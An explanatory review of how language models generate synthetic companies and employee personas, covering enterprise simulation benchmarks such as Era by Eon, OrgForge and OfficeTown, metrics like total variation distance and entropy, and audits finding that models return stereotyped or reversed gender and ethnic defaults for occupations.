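# Synthetic companies and employee personas generated by language models: realism, bias and how to check them

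## What it means for a generated company or workforce to be realistic

A synthetic organisation is an invented company, with staff, a structure and records such as emails, support tickets and documents. A persona is a profile of one invented person, with attributes such as age, sex and job, and usually a short biography. Large language models can now write both in any quantity, for people who cannot get real company records or who would otherwise spend weeks recruiting real respondents. How well these inventions replace the real thing depends on what "realistic" means. The word has at least three meanings here, and in practice a generated company or persona can be realistic in one sense but not in another.

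Office software agents are programs in which a language model works through email, tickets and documents on a user's behalf. Their developers need an office to test them in. *Generating a Consistent Enterprise* (2026) builds companies from a short specification because real enterprise records are confidential. *SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that monitor applications over long periods, fills ten simulated applications with the accounts of 100 personas. People who test hiring tools need matched applicants instead. To find out whether a résumé screener treats men and women alike, they can invent applicants for the same job who differ only in sex, then compare the scores.

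Market researchers and political scientists use personas to simulate surveys. They put a persona and a question into the prompt and count the model's answer as a respondent's. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) summarises studies of this approach, whose results vary a great deal. Across 57 surveys, one method reproduced people's ranking of personal-care products by purchase intent about 90% as consistently as people reproduce their own answers when asked twice. In simulations of the European Social Survey, the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03 without a country label in the prompt and 0.52 with one.

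### How a language model writes a person

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The program then draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" is likely to follow "Can you come" and "bananas" is not. Changing "come" to "eat" reverses this.

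The same loop produces an employee. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) studied how models portray 41 American occupations. They asked for a profile of a person with a given job in the United States, in seven fields: name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. If the name comes first, drawing "Maria" rather than "James" largely determines the gender, and everything written so far shapes the biography.

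*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes a model as a tree of all the texts it could write, with a probability on every branch. Repeating a prompt gives a different profile because two responses can diverge at the first name and stay different from there. The probabilities come from training on text, not from a register of employees. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) points out that a model told to act as a 30-year-old Midwestern farmer imitates what such a person might say, so the result is not a sample from the population of farmers.

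Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. The rule, as *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives it, is to raise each token's probability $Q(x)$ to the power $1/t$ and rescale so that the results add up to 1:

$$Q^{t}(x) = \frac{Q(x)^{1/t}}{\sum_i Q(x_i)^{1/t}}$$

A temperature of $t = 1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If a model gives "she" a probability of 0.9 and "he" 0.1, the split becomes 0.75 to 0.25 at $t = 2$ and about 0.99 to 0.01 at $t = 0.5$. As $t$ approaches 0, the probability of "she" approaches 1.

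Raising the temperature adds variety, but it has little effect when one answer already has nearly all the probability. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 requests. On some tasks of this kind, the most likely answer was about a million times as probable as the next. Reducing those odds to 70/30 would take a temperature near 17, but the interface allows at most 2. The pattern was milder for survey questions. Of 100 persona-question pairs, each repeated 50 times at temperature 1, 57 produced the same answer every time.

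High temperatures can also garble the text. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared sets of 990 ideas from GPT-4o. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of distinct categories from 22 to 23, and at 2.0 the output was often too garbled to classify. Some newer models don't let users change the temperature. Claude Opus 5 rejects any value but the default, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*, and Claude Fable 5 accepts only 1.0 or no value, according to Amazon Web Services' *Claude Fable 5* page.

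### Three senses of "realistic"

A profile is plausible if a reader who sees only that profile finds nothing wrong with it. The salary suits the job, for example, and the person is old enough to have had that career. Models met this standard early, at least for short texts. Argyle and colleagues had 2,873 people judge four-word descriptions of Democrats and Republicans written by either survey respondents or GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The judges thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the GPT-3 lists.

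Proportions can be right or wrong only across a whole set of personas, not in a single profile. A generated population is a set of personas judged together, as one would judge a workforce or a country's adults. Its reference distribution is the set of official or measured proportions used for comparison, and its fidelity is how closely its own proportions match them.

A generated population can also be realistic in the sense that using it leads to the same conclusion as using real people would, such as the same survey result, the same verdict on a hiring tool or the same ranking of software agents. Good proportions do not guarantee this. Jang and colleagues copied the demographics of their personas from the actual respondents to Pew Research Center surveys, and the simulated answers still missed the real ones by 0.48 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A less exact demographic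 match had given 0.46, which is statistically no different. Good proportions are not always necessary either. When the researchers dropped the personas and asked the model to estimate how the public's answers would divide, the error fell to 0.22.

The demographic mix of a generated workforce may hardly matter for some tests of office software. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) includes employees who have left the company but still own records, because questions about access and departures recur in office work. An agent looking for those records faces much the same task whatever the share of women on the staff.

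### A firm of 100 people

The profiles in a generated workforce can all be believable even when the proportions are wrong. Suppose an invented payroll software firm employs 60 developers and 40 administrators, and official figures put women at 20% of such developers and 70% of such administrators. A matching workforce would have 12 female developers and 28 female administrators. A model asked for 100 profiles instead returns 60 male developers and 40 female administrators. The table compares this result (firm A) with the reference distribution and with another invented firm (firm B), where sex was assigned at the right overall rate but without regard to job.

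| | Reference | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women developers | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| Men developers | 48 | 60 | 36 |
| Women administrators | 28 | 40 | 16 |
| Men administrators | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| Women in the whole firm | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total variation distance, sex and job combined | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Entropy of sex among developers | 0.72 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Entropy of sex among administrators | 0.88 | 0 | 0.97 |

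A marginal distribution gives the proportions of one attribute taken alone. Both generated firms match the marginal distribution of sex exactly, with 40% women and 60% men. A joint distribution gives the proportions of combinations of attributes, such as women developers, and neither firm gets these right. Cramér's V, a statistic for how strongly two attributes are associated, would also reveal this error. The same problem can occur with opinions. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, describe a model that gets the support for each of two policies right but misses that supporters of one tend to oppose the other. Joint distributions are also harder to obtain, because real datasets tend to record only some of each person's attributes. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) argues that nobody can reconstruct whole people from such partial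 data.

Total variation distance puts a number on the mismatch. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of proportions $p$ and $q$:

$$TV(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

For firm A, each of the four combinations is off by 0.12, so the distance is half of 0.48, or 0.24. This means that 24 of the 100 employees would have to change category for the firm to match the reference. Firm B has the same distance even though its error is in the opposite direction, because the distance measures only the size of an error. Firm A shows stereotype exaggeration, in which the existing majority in each job becomes larger than it really is, while firm B removes the difference between the jobs altogether.

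A marginal distribution can also fail to match the reference. Suppose the reference has 100 employees, with 35 under 35, 45 aged 35 to 54 and 20 aged 55 or over, and the model returns 80, 20 and 0 for the same groups. The distance for age alone is half of 0.45 + 0.25 + 0.20, which is 0.45.

Entropy measures how evenly a population is spread over categories:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

An empty category adds zero to the entropy. Entropy is 0 when everyone is in one category, and its maximum depends on the number of categories (1 for two, 2 for four). For the developers in the reference, it is $-0.2\log_2 0.2 - 0.8\log_2 0.8$, or 0.72. For the developers in firm A, it is 0. This is a case of what researchers call modal generation, where nearly every persona in a group gets the same, most typical attribute. For age, the entropy is 1.51 in the reference and 0.72 among the generated staff.

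Entropy measures diversity, or how varied a generated population is, whether or not its proportions are right. Coverage measures, another kind, show how much of the possible range of people a set includes. If firm A's developers were 48 women and 12 men, their entropy would be 0.72, the same as in the reference, but their distance from the reference would be 0.60. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found a similar mismatch in OLMo, an openly released model. Raising its temperature to about 1.9 made its entropy match that of its training text, but the distribution still did not match and the quality of the text was worse.

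Measuring diversity across a whole firm can also miss problems within jobs. The entropy of sex across firm A is 0.97, the same as in the reference, and the problem appears only when men and women are counted within each job. Rios-Sialer argues more generally that diversity has meaning only relative to a context. For example, a hundred texts can use a large vocabulary and still convey much the same thing.

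Real firms don't match the averages exactly, either. If each of the 60 developers were a woman with probability 0.2, independently of the others, the team would usually have between 6 and 18 women, and about one team in 650,000 would have none. Real hiring decisions are not independent, and all-male teams do exist, so one generated firm with an all-male team is weak evidence of bias, but fifty in a row from the same prompt would be strong evidence.

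### What a reference distribution is for

The reference distribution describes the world as it is, but does not settle what a generated population should look like. Van der Linden and colleagues, who compare their personas with US labour statistics, call those figures "a descriptive baseline rather than a normative ideal" and warn that reproducing them can make existing inequities look natural. They build on earlier research into image search, which distinguished between results that mirror the real workforce, exaggerate its imbalances, or show groups in equal numbers.

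Whether a generated population should match the real one depends on its purpose. A simulated election poll needs the electorate as it is. A test of a hiring tool may work better with 30 women among 60 developers than with 12, even if 12 is closer to the real share, because 12 is too few to show much about how the tool treats women. Reference figures also have gaps. Those used by van der Linden and colleagues record only men and women and do not report combinations such as Black women, so nobody can use them to check how a generated workforce represents other genders or such combinations.

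### Origins and the five views

In 2022, Argyle and colleagues introduced a way to simulate survey samples, which they called silicon sampling. They wrote short backstories from the demographic details of real participants in American surveys, gave them to GPT-3 one at a time, and collected one simulated respondent for each person. Because internet users are not representative of most populations, the mix of people came from the surveys, and the model supplied only the link from background to opinion. According to *Polypersona* (2025), Tencent AI Lab's Persona Hub project drew a billion personas from web data in 2024 to help models write varied material, from mathematics problems to game characters. Its public release held 200,000 personas, according to *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). *MatrAIx* (2026) has since reached 8.3 billion records, roughly one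 for every person alive. Accuracy has not improved as much as these collections have grown. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested two ways of simulating respondents with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and found that both still diverged meaningfully from human samples.

Five groups now disagree about what a generated population should get right. Builders of synthetic companies, including the makers of Era by Eon, want an office whose people and records fit together well enough to test software in. Auditors such as van der Linden and colleagues object that a model returns one typical worker per occupation instead of a workforce. A third group trusts official statistics. It first draws age, sex, occupation and income from them, as *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) does with census data, and then has the model write only the text around those figures. *Persona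 Generators* (2026) puts covering the full range of people ahead of matching their real proportions, because a product that suits average users may fail unusual ones. Others, including Rios-Sialer, study how the people are described. In love stories about a nurse, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku defaulted to a woman in a heterosexual relationship, and it wrote more same-sex couples when the opening words made the nurse a man.

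## How synthetic companies are built, and the builders' case for them

Because companies keep their records confidential, developers of office software have to test it on substitutes. Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues (2026), in *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon*, explain why the usual ones are poor. Software vendors' demonstration accounts hold a handful of records, and hand-built test datasets cover one or two applications and go out of date. Few real archives are open to researchers, and those are narrow. Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge*, notes that the Enron email corpus is two decades old and comes from one pathological company, while the newer Avocado collection has email but no tickets or financial records.

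Builders invent the whole company because confidentiality prevents them from training a statistical generator on a private dataset to imitate it. Early versions took a lot of manual work. TheAgentCompany, a 2024 benchmark, put a fictional software firm on four collaboration tools, and its creators wrote the tasks themselves. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* reports that the best agent completed roughly a quarter of them. Newer systems generate most of the company automatically, but they vary widely in how much they leave to a language model.

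### One set of facts behind every application

Era by Eon, which the company Eon described in September 2026, starts from five values: an industry (one of ten), a size (one of six tiers, from 10 to 20,000 employees), a business model (selling to businesses, to consumers or to both), the list of applications the synthetic company uses, and a seed. The seed is a number that fixes every random choice, so the same five values produce the same company, byte for byte, on any machine.

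A program uses these values to build an entity graph, a single object that holds every fact about the company and the links between them. It builds the workforce first. Each employee gets a position on a job ladder, a manager, a hire date, an employment type and a home country, which determines their holidays and working hours. The mix of departments depends on the company's size and stage of growth. In one example from *The Era by Eon Benchmark*, a company of 200 people has a fifth of its staff in sales and a third in engineering. The program then adds customers, with roughly twenty in each salesperson's territory, followed by deals, documents, chat messages, support tickets and recorded calls. Because later records refer to earlier ones, every ticket comes from a contact at an existing customer and every deal belongs to someone in sales.

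The program then presents this graph through simulators of 66 business products, including Salesforce (customer records), Zendesk (support tickets) and Slack (chat). Each simulator selects the data its product would store and converts it to that product's format. For example, a sales call appears in Gong, a call-recording product, with its full transcript, and in Salesforce as a logged activity attached to a customer and a deal. The two records agree on the time and the participants because they come from the same entry in the graph. The simulators never exchange data, since each can rebuild the graph from the seed.

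This only works if changing one part of the program doesn't change the rest of the company. A computer produces random numbers in a fixed sequence. If the whole generator shared one sequence, adding an attribute to employees would use up extra numbers and change every customer name and ticket time that came later. Era therefore gives each of its 21 subsystems, such as customers, text and time off, its own sequence. Some values are isolated further; a salesperson's call volume, for instance, depends only on the seed and on which salesperson it is. In principle, a tester could therefore change who the employees are while keeping the same deals and tickets, and see whether the software under test behaves differently.

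The company's statistics come from a table of 13 reference targets, which are figures or patterns the builders take to be typical of real business data. For example, the targets set about half of support tickets at normal priority and 8% at urgent, and they put the median deal for a mid-sized firm selling software to other businesses at about $48,000. Ten of the targets are based on industry statistics, operational experience or structural knowledge, and three are estimates. The program also adds flaws to 3% of records, such as duplicates, empty fields and inconsistent spellings, because real data has them and software has to handle them.

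All 13 targets concern tickets, deals, sales leads, calls, customers or the timing of events. None concerns the company's own staff, and Gruenbaum and colleagues' list of employee attributes includes neither age nor sex. The high realism scores they report therefore apply to business records, not to the make-up of a workforce.

The tickets, chat messages, call transcripts and documents all come from templates with slots for names, dates and amounts. A language model writes almost none of this material. The templates make the text repetitive. An early version of one very large company had 74,167 lines of call transcript built from only 42 sentences. After revisions, the same company had 19,794 distinct lines, though the most common one still appeared 631 times. Gruenbaum and colleagues accept that templates cannot reproduce the full range of style, ambiguity and error in human writing.

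The model only designs extra databases for the company's internal applications. A person writes a list of business questions, such as which customers have unpaid invoices older than 30 days. The model proposes tables and columns that could answer them, along with a plan for filling each column. Code checks the design, repairs clerical mistakes and sends bad designs back to the model. Once a design passes, ordinary code fills in the rows without the model. Any bias in Era's staff therefore comes from the tables and rules its programmers wrote, not from choices a model makes while generating a company.

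### Rules for the events, a model for the prose

OrgForge, which appeared in March 2026, uses a model to write the text but tries to keep the model's output from determining the facts. The user writes a configuration file with the company's name, industry, structure and personas. A program then simulates the company one day at a time, tracking who is on call, which tickets are open, which systems have failed and how stressed each engineer is, and records every significant action in a log. When the model writes a chat thread or an email, its prompt contains the relevant facts from the simulation.

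The rules are detailed. An engineer has a daily capacity of 6 units, minus 1.5 when on call and minus 2 when stress is above 80 on a 100-point scale. To assign tickets, the program scores how well each engineer's expertise matches the ticket's title, then reduces the score for stress. A stress level of 50 halves it. Customers write in only when a rule gives them a reason, such as the failure of a component they depend on. If only the Redis database fails, a customer that uses Kafka and PostgreSQL has no reason to complain about it. A tester can then ask which customers never complained and know the right answer.

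Flynt gives the example of an invoice with an unexplained $200 credit. A database failure spanned three calendar days, and the customer's contract allowed one, which left two days of breach. The customer pays $5,000 a month, and each day of breach earns a credit of 2%, so the credit is $5,000 × 0.02 × 2 = $200. The invoice shows the amount, the incident report gives the cause and the complaint email confirms that the customer noticed, but only the log contains the whole explanation.

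Flynt describes the boundary between program and model as strict, but in practice the model has some influence over events. The model proposes each department's plan for the day, which the program checks against a few rules. For example, everyone in the plan must exist, and nobody may hold a celebration while the systems are in poor health. The model also makes some decisions that the program acts on, including whether a code change passes review and whether a customer's reply moves a deal forward.

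The model can also generate new employees. When an engineer leaves, the program schedules a replacement for 14 days later by default and has the model generate a complete persona, including a name, expertise, writing style, social role and typing quirks. The one constraint Flynt mentions is that the name must not match an existing one. In a 60-day reference run that began with 41 employees, four people left and four joined. If the model keeps supplying the replacements, generated personas will gradually replace the hand-written ones in a long simulation.

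### What OrgForge's fidelity experiment found

Flynt tested whether the simulation keeps documents closer to the facts than a model working alone. The experiment covered ten incidents, such as system failures, and compared OrgForge with two simpler methods. In the parallel method, a model wrote five documents about an incident separately, all from the same brief. In the chained method, it wrote them one after another and could see the earlier ones. Flynt scored how well each document matched the facts with a weighted average:

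$$\Delta = 0.35\,s_{\text{ent}} + 0.45\,s_{\text{nli}} + 0.20\,s_{\text{num}}$$

Here $s_{\text{ent}}$ is the share of the relevant people and identifiers that the document mentions, $s_{\text{nli}}$ is a second model's score for whether the text implies the recorded facts, and $s_{\text{num}}$ measures whether the numbers agree to within 15%.

| | OrgForge | Chained | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
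| Match with the facts | 0.996 | 0.540 | 0.532 |
| Agreement on names and components | 0.992 | 0.850 | 0.647 |
| Documents per incident | 19.5 | 5 | 5 |

When the model could see its earlier documents, the documents agreed with each other much more but were hardly any closer to the facts. Flynt calls this consistent hallucination. If the model invents a cause for the failure in the first document, it repeats that cause in the others, and checking only for agreement will miss the error. This is the experiment's most useful result, because both simpler methods used the same brief and measures.

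OrgForge's own lead is harder to interpret. Flynt compared OrgForge's documents with the log entry that opened the incident, but compared the other methods' documents with the written brief, and one reference may be easier to match than the other. The measure of agreement also differed. For OrgForge it was the share of names in a document that also appear in the simulation's records, and for the other methods it was the overlap between pairs of documents. Suppose a ticket names an engineer and a database, while an email about the same incident names only the database. Both are accurate, so each would score 1 on OrgForge's measure, but the overlap between them is only 0.5. Some of the gap in the second row therefore probably comes from using different measures.

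### From a short description to a staff

In two systems from the autumn of 2026, the model also invents the employees. One is WinSyn, built at Microsoft Research India (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026, *WINSYN*). It starts from a short account of a project, which can be a real document, such as a post from the engineering blog of the payments company Stripe, or a newsletter that a model invented. The model expands this account into a company with 20 to 25 employees, each with a name, role, team, background, personality and skills, and then works out who reports to whom.

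The model also generates the work from the top down. It divides the project into five to ten large pieces, divides those into tasks, and writes a diary entry for each task on each working day. It then writes questions and answers based on the diaries. It writes the emails only after the answers are settled, and the emails may add detail but must not change any answer. Finally, it adds distracting emails, such as out-of-office replies and threads in which someone makes a mistake and then corrects it.

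People designed these stages and the types of question, and programs check the plot. For example, the programs confirm that no chain of tasks loops back on itself and that each document exists before a colleague needs it. Separate model calls identify problems in the output and request corrections. A recurring error is a description that mentions an event before it has happened. The checks also cover whether work is spread evenly across the staff, but none of the checks Sutradhar and colleagues list compares the staff with a real team.

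All this checking takes many model calls. The four finished datasets contain 127 to 181 emails each and took 5,284 to 8,188 calls each, or roughly 30 to 65 per email. The number of calls grows approximately with the square of the number of employees, so building much larger companies this way would be impractical.

Sutradhar and colleagues considered giving model-driven employees goals and letting them interact freely, but decided against it because the conversations might wander and nobody would know the correct answers to questions about them. *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system much closer to that idea. The user describes an organisation, in as little as one sentence, and the system generates departments, roles, reporting lines and invented customers. A model then plays each employee.

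One of these organisations, Juniper Financial Modelling, prepares forecasts and cost analyses for small and mid-sized businesses. It has 12 professionals in seven departments, and three initial customers. The settings limited the model's choice of staff numbers, with a target of 12 and a maximum of 16. Devon Arata, a senior financial modeller, can build internal models and delegate work to an assistant (also a model), but cannot release anything outside the firm. The employees exchange messages, hold meetings and review what their assistants produce. A program controls the clock, the permissions and the actions available to each person. Over 181 simulated days, the number of work files at Juniper grew from 27 to 497.

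To make the roles realistic, OfficeTown draws on job descriptions from O*NET, an American database of occupations, and ESCO, its European counterpart. These describe a job's tasks and skills, so they can help show what a senior financial modeller does all day, but not how old such people tend to be, how many are women, or whether a real firm of 12 people would have seven departments. In their ethics statement, Wei and colleagues call the organisations "examples rather than authoritative representations" of occupations, institutions or demographic groups.

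### Job structures fixed in advance

*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that investigate cyberattacks, sets the makeup of the workforce before the simulation starts. The paper includes part of the configuration file for Meridian Healthcare Partners, an invented hospital network with 300 employees, 13 departments and 60 job titles. The file assigns 30% of employees to Clinical Operations and 15% to Nursing. Attending physicians make up 20% of Clinical Operations, and registered nurses make up 35% of Nursing. The network therefore has 18 attending physicians (300 × 0.30 × 0.20) and about 16 registered nurses (300 × 0.15 × 0.35).

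Those shares look wrong for a hospital network, where registered nurses normally far outnumber attending physicians. The published excerpt gives no source for them. Still, anyone who reads the file can see the problem and correct the shares, whereas a staff list that a model writes from a one-sentence description has no stated shares to correct.

A program generates Meridian's logins, file activity and network traffic from rules for each job, and a model writes the email scenarios and the catalogue of files that the program draws on. The job mix matters more here than in most office benchmarks because it affects which false alarms the agent faces. LEGION hides attacks among harmless events that look suspicious, such as late-night sessions and logins by travelling executives, so the agent has to know what is normal for each role. Registered nurses connect through a virtual private network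 (VPN) about 3% of the time and systems administrators about 38% of the time, so a remote login that is routine for an administrator can be unusual for a nurse.

HERB, a benchmark for searching company records, has a much simpler structure. Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, divide an invented software company into six organisations, each with five products and ten roles, such as software engineer and product manager. The company has 530 employees, an average of about nine per role in each organisation. Meridian has a little over half as many employees but 60 job titles. For HERB, people wrote 41 question templates and designed nine workflows, such as drafting and reviewing a product plan. Language models then generated the chat messages, meeting transcripts and documents that those workflows would leave behind.

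The table shows who or what makes the main decisions in each system.

| System | Who works there | What happens | Who writes the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Era by Eon | Program, based on size and growth stage | Program, based on reference targets | Templates |
| OrgForge | User's configuration file, with a model inventing replacements | Program, with a model proposing daily plans and making some decisions | Model |
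| WinSyn | Model | Model, within a schedule that programs check | Model |
| OfficeTown | Model, within a staffing limit | Model-driven employees, within a program's rules | Model |
| LEGION | Configuration file | Program, plus attacks designed by a security expert | Model, as reusable templates |
| HERB | Fixed structure of organisations and roles | Workflows designed by people | Model |

Evidence about the workers that language models generate therefore applies most directly to WinSyn, OfficeTown and OrgForge's replacement hires. In the other systems, the quality of the job mix depends on the numbers people enter.

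### The builders' case

The builders' best argument for basing a company on a single set of facts is that office agents have to answer questions that draw on more than one application. One question in *The Era by Eon Benchmark* asks for the total recorded call time of the customer with the most valuable open deals. The deals are in Salesforce and the calls are in Gong, so the question only makes sense if the same customer appears in both. A model that writes the records separately can easily break that link, and Flynt's chained documents show that records can agree and still be wrong. A single set of facts solves both problems. It also allows controlled comparisons, because two copies of an Era company can have the same people, customers and calls but use different software.

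Because the program has a record of every fact, it can also produce an exact answer key, which nobody has for a real company. Era calculates each answer from the finished records. For its internal databases, it adds near misses, records that meet all but one of a question's conditions. For a question about failed jobs in Europe that nobody has deleted, the database also contains a failed European job that someone did delete, so an agent that doesn't check for deletion gets the wrong answer. Some questions have no answer in the data, and the correct response is to say so.

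A question with a correct answer can still be unfair if the agent has no way to reach that answer. An early Era question required matching calls to contacts through an internal identifier that the call system does not show to users. The builders found the problem by checking every answer through the same interfaces that agents use, and they now reject such questions.

Not all the answer keys are this exact. In WinSyn, a model writes the answers and another model call checks them against the diaries. OfficeTown grades work against lists of criteria that a model drafts, a second model reviews and experts help to refine. These methods can handle questions that no simple calculation can answer, such as how a project is going. They can also introduce a model's mistakes into the answer key.

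The builders' simplest argument is privacy. The records don't describe real employees or customers, so builders can publish the whole company and others can repeat the test. The payment-card and bank-account numbers in Era's documents come from ranges reserved for testing or carry markers. The only real business data in Era is summary statistics, some from Eon's own operations.

The demographic mix of the staff hardly affects many of these tests, but it matters more when the software judges people, for example by deciding whose work looks unsatisfactory or whose behaviour looks suspicious.

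### What the builders have measured

Most of the builders' evaluations measure how well AI systems perform in the invented company. In Era, nine models answered 33 questions three times each, and their accuracy ranged from 42.4% to 76.8%. They averaged 92.6% on simple filtering but 3.7% on questions that required several linked steps. With so few questions, only three of the 36 differences between pairs of models were statistically reliable. In HERB, the best search system scored an average of 32.96 out of 100. LEGION's agents found most of the evidence of an attack (recall 0.82 to 0.88) but also reported many false leads (precision 0.61 to 0.72).

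Sutradhar and colleagues tested two question-answering agents on WinSyn. The agents scored between 0.69 and 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the same model had generated the data, answered the questions and graded the answers, which the researchers acknowledge makes the results less reliable. When they used a different model to answer and another to grade, the scores fell to between 0.46 and 0.69.

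These results show that the tests are hard and can separate at least some strong systems from weak ones. They don't show that the companies are realistic, since an agent could also struggle with an unrealistic one. Some failures in Era also reflect the test's limits. Each model had 25 turns and 40 tool calls per question, and 106 of the 891 runs ended before the model gave an answer.

OfficeTown provides the best evidence that an invented company can be useful beyond its own test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fully completed 74.4% of its 406 tasks, ahead of xAI's Grok-4.7 at 58.4%. Wei and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on work from the invented offices. Its score on 79 tasks from GDPval, a separate benchmark of professional work, rose from 65.75 to 73.65. The training clearly carried over to other tasks, but the model was also learning from stronger models, and the comparison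 is with its own score before training. Imitating those models on ordinary tasks, without a simulated organisation, might have helped as much.

Wei and colleagues also had 71 experts comment on whether the tasks were realistic and the grading criteria fair. Their comments are useful evidence about the tasks and grading, but the experts did not review the make-up of the staff. WinSyn is the most explicit about this gap. It includes the diversity of personas in what makes company data statistically realistic, and states that it did not measure how closely its data matches real companies in that respect.

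## The case that models produce a typical worker instead of a workforce

When a language model invents a company's staff, as in WinSyn and OfficeTown, the mix of men and women and of ethnic groups depends on the model's defaults, because nobody sets it. Several research groups have measured these defaults by asking models to invent thousands of people and counting the results. They find that a model asked repeatedly for a nurse or an engineer tends to return much the same person.

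Van der Linden and colleagues presented the largest of these audits at a conference on algorithmic fairness in June 2026. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), Google's Gemini 2.5 (2025), DeepSeek V3.1 from China (2025) and Mistral-medium from France, for which the paper gives no version. Every request used the same wording except for the job title, and each started a new conversation so that the model could not balance one profile against another. They compared the profiles with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey, which gives the share of women and of four racial and ethnic groups in each occupation in 2023.

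Three of the models wrote 10,000 profiles for each of the 41 occupations, and DeepSeek wrote 1,000. That comes to about 1.27 million profiles (41 × 31,000), but the paper reports over 1.5 million. Neither the methods section nor the appendices explain the difference. It hardly affects the conclusions, because 1,000 profiles per job are enough to reveal defaults as strong as those the audit found.

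### One gender per job

For each occupation, van der Linden and colleagues calculated the share of profiles in the most common gender and the most common racial or ethnic group. The table gives the median across the 41 occupations.

| Model | Commonest gender | Commonest racial or ethnic group |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral-medium | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | 62% |

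In at least half of the occupations, DeepSeek and Mistral-medium gave practically every worker the same gender. Gender entropy across these jobs averages 0.66 out of a possible 1 in the real workforce, but it averaged 0.15 for Mistral-medium, 0.30 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for Gemini.

Race varied more. Its entropy averages about 1.3 in the official figures, out of a possible 2. Gemini came close at 1.26, while the other three models scored between 0.62 and 0.83. But Gemini still gave nearly everyone in some jobs the same race. It made 99.9% of housekeepers and 96% of cooks Hispanic, compared with 52% and 40% in the official figures. The other three models also made nearly every housekeeper Hispanic.

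A typical nurse is arguably a reasonable answer each time, because the model is asked for "a profile" of one nurse and isn't told about the thousands of other requests. The fault appears only when someone treats the collected answers as a workforce. That doesn't help anyone who builds a staff one persona at a time, as OrgForge does with its replacement hires. An obvious experiment is to ask for "a random engineer" instead of "a typical" one. Van der Linden and colleagues propose this but did not run it, and the providers have since retired some of the model versions the team tested.

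Salaries show a similar loss of variety. The models ranked occupations by pay fairly well (their rank correlation with the official figures was 0.73 to 0.80), but they overstated pay at the top. GPT-4's median salary for chief executives was 132% above the official median, and Gemini's was 1,425% above it. Within a job, the pay gap between men and women almost disappeared. In the occupations with enough official data, men typically earn $7,592 a year more than women, but the median gap was $0 for three of the models and $750 for Gemini. Real male software developers earn about $14,000 more than female ones, while three of the models gave both the same salary.

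The pay comparison covers only 11 to 24 occupations, depending on the model. Official earnings for both sexes exist for only 25 of the 41 occupations, and an occupation also drops out if a model generates only one sex for it, for example by making every electrician a man. The result still matters for testing payroll or pay-equity software on a generated company, because the data would contain no pay gap for the software to detect.

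### When the default is not the real majority

The majority gender among the workers each model generated for a job usually matched the real one, but in 27 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model (16%), it was the opposite. In 20 of these cases, the model made women the majority in a job where most workers are men. Chefs are the clearest example. Women make up 23% of American chefs, but the four models' figures ranged from 59% to 100%. Three of the four models also made most chemists and doctors women, although the real shares are 36% and 46%.

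Ten of the reversals came from Gemini. Among them, engineers went from 15% women to 78%, and software developers went from 20% to 85%. Van der Linden and colleagues link this to Google's known efforts to make Gemini's output more diverse, and suggest that such efforts can overshoot.

Entropy can fail to reveal reversals like these. Among software developers, the entropy of sex is 0.72 in reality and 0.61 in Gemini's version, so most of the variety remains, but the total variation distance is 0.65. Entropy is even more misleading for engineers, because it rises from 0.61 in reality to 0.76 in Gemini's version, while the distance is 0.63.

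Distance alone can also mislead. A model that made every software developer a man would look closest to the real workforce, with a distance of only 0.20, far lower than Gemini's, but its entropy would be 0. An auditor needs the distance, the entropy and the direction of the error.

### Separating a uniform shift from exaggeration

A model can get the proportions wrong in two ways that call for different remedies. It can add women to every job, whatever the job is. Or it can push each job further towards whichever sex already dominates it. Van der Linden and colleagues separate the two by fitting a curve to the 41 occupations. If $x$ is a group's official share of an occupation, $\tilde{x}$ is the median of those shares and $m$ is the group's share among the generated workers, the curve is

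$$\ln\frac{m}{1-m} = \alpha + \beta\,(x-\tilde{x})$$

The intercept $\alpha$ gives the model's share in an occupation where the official share is at the median. The uniform shift is the difference between the model's share and the official share at that point. The slope $\beta$ measures how fast the model's share rises as the official share rises. For women, a curve that matched the official figures would have a slope of roughly 4 to 5 on this scale, and a steeper curve indicates stereotype exaggeration.

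The median official share of women is 36%. The fitted intercept and slope are −0.13 and 14.9 for GPT-4, and −0.93 and 6.8 for Gemini. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following shares.

| Women in the occupation, official | GPT-4's curve | Gemini's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 12% |
| 36% | 47% | 28% |
| 60% | 97% | 67% |
| 80% | almost 100% | 89% |

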